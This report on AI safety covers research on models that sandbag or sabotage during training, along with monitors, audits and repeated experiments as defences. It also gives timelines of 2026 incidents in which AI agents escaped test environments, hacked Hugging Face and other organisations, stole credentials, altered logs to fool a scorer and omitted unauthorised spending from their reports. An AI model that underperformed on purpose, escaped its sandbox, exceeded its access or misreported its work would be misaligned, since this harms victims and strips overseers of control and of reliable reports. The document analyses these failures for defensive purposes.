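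Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model shows. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores the same, none is above average, and the scores do not change the model.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) studies models that change what they try during training to influence its outcome. Such a model would have to be extremely consistent. Suppose a company trains it on 10,000 tasks with eight attempts at each. If the model shows its full ability in one attempt in 1,000, training will have about 80 good examples to reinforce. If it does so only once in a million attempts, there is an 8% chance of getting even one.

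To test whether training could fail in this way, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models to underperform on certain biology or AI research tasks, then tried to recover the hidden ability with reinforcement learning. Unlike the 2024 models, these could resist, and their scores stayed low while their performance on related tasks did not drop. They may have been able to resist because they followed a deliberate strategy, while the earlier models only imitated a weaker model.

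Other defences worked better. Monitors could detect the models from their reasoning or from their actions alone. Training on outside examples of good work also quickly restored the hidden ability, because the models couldn't keep good answers out of the training data.

This suggests starting training with a few good examples and then continuing with reinforcement learning. Another model or an expert can usually supply the examples for a standard coding exercise, but the company may have no trusted source of examples for research that only its newest model can do.

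Jang and colleagues also examined leading models that nobody had trained to resist. When these models had enough information about their training, they sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their attempts. They did so more often when they found the information in their surroundings than when they got it from their instructions. They lacked mainly the inclination to act on such reasoning, which is reassuring for now but could change in later models.

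Training can restore a model's score without removing its inclination to sandbag. In *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, models held back because their standing instructions told them to. Training restored their performance by making them worse at following such instructions in general, and it didn't make them averse to sandbagging. The company still gets the work it wanted, but it has less reason to trust the model on tasks that the training didn't cover.

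### Searching research for planted flaws

A few falsified results give the company almost nothing to train on, so its defense against targeted sabotage depends on finding them. The Redwood Research study described earlier directly tested whether reviewers could find sabotage in research code, and they did not reliably catch it.

Agents can already plant some flaws of this kind. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* adds sabotage tasks to a set of realistic machine-learning problems. Some tasks require the agent to build a model with a hidden backdoor, and others a model that fails on data it hasn't seen before. Leading agents made meaningful progress on these tasks. A company that tested the second kind of model only on familiar data could believe its method worked and not discover the failure until after release.

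People may also accept a false conclusion without checking it. In a small 2024 experiment, Anthropic asked volunteers to make fictional business decisions with more documents than they could absorb and the help of an AI assistant that secretly steered them towards the wrong choice. The most aggressive version of the assistant made correct decisions less likely, but the subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Many participants noticed the steering, while others accepted the advice without scepticism.

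Auditors have done better when they examined the model instead of its work. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that colleagues had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two honest models. The three models had not learned to hide their behaviour, so Anthropic limits its claim to overt saboteurs. A model that falsified a few results might behave well throughout such an audit.

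Models that haven't been trained to sabotage rarely attempt it in tests. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) tested Gemini models in simulated coding and research jobs and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of runs. Many cases came from overeagerness, including too much role-playing. When they made the situations more realistic and removed prompts that nudged the model to misbehave, the rate usually fell close to zero.

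That is good evidence against frequent sandbagging by those models, but weaker evidence against targeted sabotage, because a rate "close to zero" may still be too high. An agent that falsified one result in 20,000 would produce five false results in 100,000 experiments, and a test with 1,000 runs would have a 95% chance of finding none. Most of the five would probably be in unimportant experiments, unless the agent deliberately chose which results to falsify.

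### Repeating decisive experiments

Average quality is a poor measure of safety against this threat. A company's AI might run 1,000 experiments a year, ten of which decide whether to release a model or rely on a safeguard. If the AI falsifies one of those ten, 99.9% of its experiments are still genuine. A random audit of 20 experiments has only a 2% chance of including the falsified one. Repeating the ten decisive experiments is certain to include it and takes half as many checks.

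A repeated experiment is also easier to interpret than a small decline in average quality, because a saboteur has to change a result by enough to reverse the decision. In the earlier example, the AI reports that two of 100 attacks got past the filter, but the true rate is 8%. A second team running its own 100 attacks would have about a 1% chance of seeing two or fewer get through. A discrepancy could be due to an honest error in the first result, but it is reason enough to delay the release.

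The second team has to work independently. If it reuses the original code, a planted bug will produce the same wrong answer twice. The same could happen if it asks another copy of the model to write new code. People should therefore write at least the scoring program themselves or use a model from a different developer. However, evidence on correlated errors suggests a different model isn't a complete safeguard.

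Checks on tests can also go wrong. One common method alters a benchmark's questions slightly to see whether the scores still measure the intended ability. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes five ways such checks can fail, and argues that they are fragile enough for their conclusions to be "silently manufactured". An auditor who finds no problem should therefore be able to show that her method would have found one, for example by first testing it on an experiment with a known flaw.

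Deciding what to repeat is harder in research than in most other work. People know in advance that a release test is important, but a minor early experiment may turn out to support two years of later work. The company can repeat an experiment when it starts to rely on the result, which could be long after the AI ran it. A detection latency of several months does little harm if nobody has relied on the result in the meantime.

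False negative results are more likely to be exceptions to this rule. If the AI makes a promising safety method look useless, the company will probably drop the method, and few people repeat an experiment to confirm that they were right to give up. The company might never discover the loss. A company should check the evidence as carefully before abandoning an important line of research as it would before a release.

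### Research time that nobody can refund

Staff can repeat an experiment, but they can't recover the months they spent building on its false result. If 20 researchers follow a false lead for five months, the company loses 100 person-months of work. Detecting the false result early limits this loss, even if the result would be just as easy to correct later.

Delay does the most harm when it affects only safety research. Suppose a model slows safety research to a third of its normal speed for a year but does its best on everything else. The company ends the year with 12 months of progress on capabilities but only four on safety. If the company then discovers the sandbagging, retraining may restore the model's full effort, but safety research will still be eight months behind.

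The company could spend more on safety research to catch up. Extra chips and agents help when experiments can run in parallel, but less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. The company could also let safety research catch up by pausing work on more capable models for eight months. That would be a major sacrifice, and a company that feared losing its lead to a rival might be unwilling to make it. It would then have to choose between releasing a model with less safety research behind it and withholding that model.

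## How long unauthorised AI actions went unnoticed in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations several times without their developers' permission. The companies later published dates, some with times to the minute, so we can measure how long the intrusions went unnoticed rather than estimate it. Each intrusion has two detection latencies, because the victim and the developer may notice it at different times. The victim can repair its own systems once it notices, but only the developer can stop the agents.

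### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running two models on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

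| Date (UTC) | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Action | An agent first obtains confidential data from Hugging Face |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Action | An agent first runs its own commands on Hugging Face's machines |
| 13 July | Victim's discovery and first repair | Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Disclosure | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
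| 20 July | Developer's discovery | OpenAI links its own agents to the attack |
| 21 July | Disclosure | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | Repair | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut network access. Hugging Face therefore took at most 58 hours from the first loss of data to notice and respond, while OpenAI took nine days to recognise its part. Most of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

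OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion partly by luck. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to find out.

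### Two months of warnings

The nine days are counted from the break-in, but the agents had been misbehaving since spring. On 12 May, an agent left a message for other agents on a server that OpenAI provided for installing software. Others replied, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then.

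On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Responders did not recognise how far the agents had got until 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server. They took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

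On 27 June, staff had already seen the activity and misjudged it, so checking more actions would not have helped. This was an auditing failure, and it continued even after the server crashed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

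The delay also affected a later model. On 11 June, 30 days after the first message, OpenAI began training the unusually persistent research model that later drove most of the attack. According to Willison's timeline, compiled from a talk by OpenAI, this model could use the server and benefit from the messages earlier models had left there.

Training then made the behaviour more common. When an agent solved a task by a route OpenAI had not intended, the automated grader often rewarded it. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one training run. It also found a sharp rise in the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents.

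### Slow responses after the alert

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12:03 on 19 July, this time about agents attacking its own systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, the agents did much of their damage:

- At 14:43, they read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage.
- At 15:59, they took full control of the machine beneath their test environment.
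- At 16:48, they created a new administrator account.
- At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent completed the exercise that OpenAI had actually given it.

A prompt alert is therefore of limited use if staff need an afternoon to act on it. OpenAI took even longer to stop the models themselves. By 23 July it had shut down all the work it knew of on that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version.

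OpenAI has since set much shorter deadlines. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't confirm a false alarm within another 30. A one-hour response would have been too slow to keep the first Hugging Face credentials secret, because an agent posted them on the message board 26 minutes after obtaining them. But it would have been fast enough to stop the agents before they ran their first commands, about 11 hours later.

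OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads models' reasoning text, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. However, the company developed this monitoring knowing what the agents had done, so the claim is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitoring would detect new kinds of behaviour.

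### What the companies could undo

Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The agents had altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software, but that change never reached the live service.

On its own systems, OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the whole group of machines. Agents had also replaced a trusted piece of software on the server with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run it, so staff could undo that sabotage by deleting a file. If another job had run it, they would also have had to trace what that job did.

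Nobody can undo the copying. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and read private data, including five customer datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that these datasets were the only customer content the agents accessed. OpenAI can delete its copies, but the agents had also put some of the private data in public repositories, where others could have downloaded it.

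Stolen credentials are a middle case because a company can make them useless by replacing them, but it has to find them all first. On 19 July, agents powered by a different model regained administrator control of OpenAI's server using key material that the earlier agents had left behind.

### How many agents took part, and why

Wijk and Cotra of METR, along with Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A lapse in one agent can therefore spread quickly to hundreds of others.

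Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July. A random 2% sample would have included roughly 350 of them, so even a fairly poor reviewer would probably have noticed something wrong. The difficulty was that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A threat that moves this fast calls for an automatic pause.

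The agents apparently wanted to cheat on the test. Many ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for a way to fool it.

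Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were worried about, so the agents' existing answers would have passed. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to get the solutions themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The METR account is probably more reliable on this point, because METR's researchers could read the agents' reasoning.

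At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed interest in altering records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained false entries, though the ones METR noticed were small tests. In every case the researchers saw, the agents wrote that they meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. METR and OpenAI may have examined different records, but a developer that relies on reviewing logs afterwards would want to know which account applies to its own logs.

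The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, agreed the seven questions and could remove private information. The researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or whether the agents under investigation would have done worse things in other circumstances.

Nobody has established that any of the 2026 incidents involved a model pursuing a long-term plan against its developer. Most arose in tests or training runs, often without the safeguards that companies apply to their products. OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and tools could make attacks of this kind more than 100 times rarer. That is reassuring for ordinary customers, but a company's newest models do much of their work in these research settings. A model hiding from its developer would probably be more careful than agents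 that discussed their plans openly, so it might go unnoticed for longer than the measured delays.

### Anthropic's three breached organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic found that three of its models had broken into three organisations during security exercises run with an outside partner, Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

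| Date | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April | Action | The earliest break-ins |
| 23 July | First response | Anthropic begins its review and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Developer's discovery | Anthropic identifies all three incidents |
| 27 July | Notice to the victims | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 30 July | Disclosure | Anthropic tells the public |

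Neither Anthropic nor the victims noticed the three intrusions at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. Detection latency for the earliest cases was between 85 and 114 days, depending on when in April they happened. Almost the entire delay came from nobody reading Anthropic's records, which already contained the evidence. Once Anthropic started looking, it found all three within two days.

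Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. If each took place in a single run, a random 2% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the three incidents. Developers therefore need an automated check on every run, even if people read only the suspicious ones. Anthropic stopped its tests as soon as it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet, a day before it confirmed a break-in. OpenAI's staff had more evidence on 27 June but let the run continue.

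The three organisations can undo only part of the harm. In PBS's account, Claude exploited basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, which are easy to fix. But GovTech reports that the incidents also involved live business data and malware that a model uploaded publicly. The organisations cannot undo the access to their data, and deleting the upload does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organisations, so the third may have started its repairs later.

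### Cases that took months to come out

OpenAI's agents accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about this in August, 44 to 74 days later. It reported the access to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI knew. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't start repairs until someone tells it, so this kind of delay adds to the harm.

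Sometimes the victim noticed first but didn't know whom to tell. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki that anyone could edit, using its pages to swap advice on cheating and hacking. Moderators began deleting these pages in June, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but outside researchers didn't make the case public until three months later. OpenAI knew about the activity for weeks before the public did, according to *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026).

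The moderators could delete the pages but could not stop the agents. One agent responded to the deletions by directing others to a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI looked at the wiki, which suggests that the developer could have ended it much earlier if it had known.

Outside researchers then found more traces. Agents had made almost 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, and had requested a single Vanderbilt University web page tens of thousands of times, according to Fortune (2026). Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, describes three months of alleged scanning, at about 175 scans a day. A high volume of requests alone evidently doesn't guarantee quick detection. A busy website receives many automated visits, and its owner may see no reason to investigate a few hundred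 more.

By 1 October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). In October, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described a later, minor case in which a research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission. The agent left the spending out of its report, so a developer relying on agents' own summaries would have missed it.

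The known cases may be a minority. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told state investigators it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to IBTimes UK. Losing control does not necessarily mean a successful attack, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the figures are right, we have no dates for about two-thirds of the incidents. We also have no dates for incidents that nobody has found, and METR's catalogue of 44 cases has the same limit.

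### The delays compared with the response windows

The fastest detection in these records came after OpenAI had tightened its security. California's complaint says an agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but no system stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Two hours would be a large improvement on nine days, but it is still twice as long as OpenAI's new deadlines allow.

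Two of the response windows calculated earlier are useful for comparison. Copying 2 terabytes of weights at 100 megabits per second takes 44 hours, and a company has 30 days before its last clean backup expires.

| Incident | Measured delay | Before 2 terabytes have left (44 hours)? | Before clean backups expire (30 days)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest break-ins | 85–114 days | No | No |
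| Medicare portal, until OpenAI knew | 44–74 days | No | No |
| Hugging Face attack, until OpenAI knew | 9 days | No | Yes |
| Control of OpenAI's server from 26 June | 9 days | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face attack, until the victim cut access | At most 58 hours | Possibly not | Yes |
| Escape of 20 September, until the run stopped (alleged) | About 2 hours | Yes | Yes |

Only the alleged September response would clearly have stopped a large model from being copied. Copying a 119-gigabyte model takes 2.6 hours at the same limit, so the September response would have stopped that too, but with little time to spare.

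The comparison is rough, because staff might notice an attempt to send out terabytes of weights sooner than most of what these agents did. But the company that detected the activity in two hours had just spent two months improving its monitoring after a public failure. A developer can't count on that speed everywhere, and even two hours is too slow for harm that needs blocking review.

For slower threats, a nine-day delay would often be short enough to catch a vulnerability before anyone exploits it, or to catch a bad batch of data that sits for several weeks before a training run. A three-month delay would be too long if the company releases code weekly or trains a new model every few weeks. Anthropic's two-day search suggests that much of the three-month delay is avoidable, since the company already had the records and only needed to examine them routinely.
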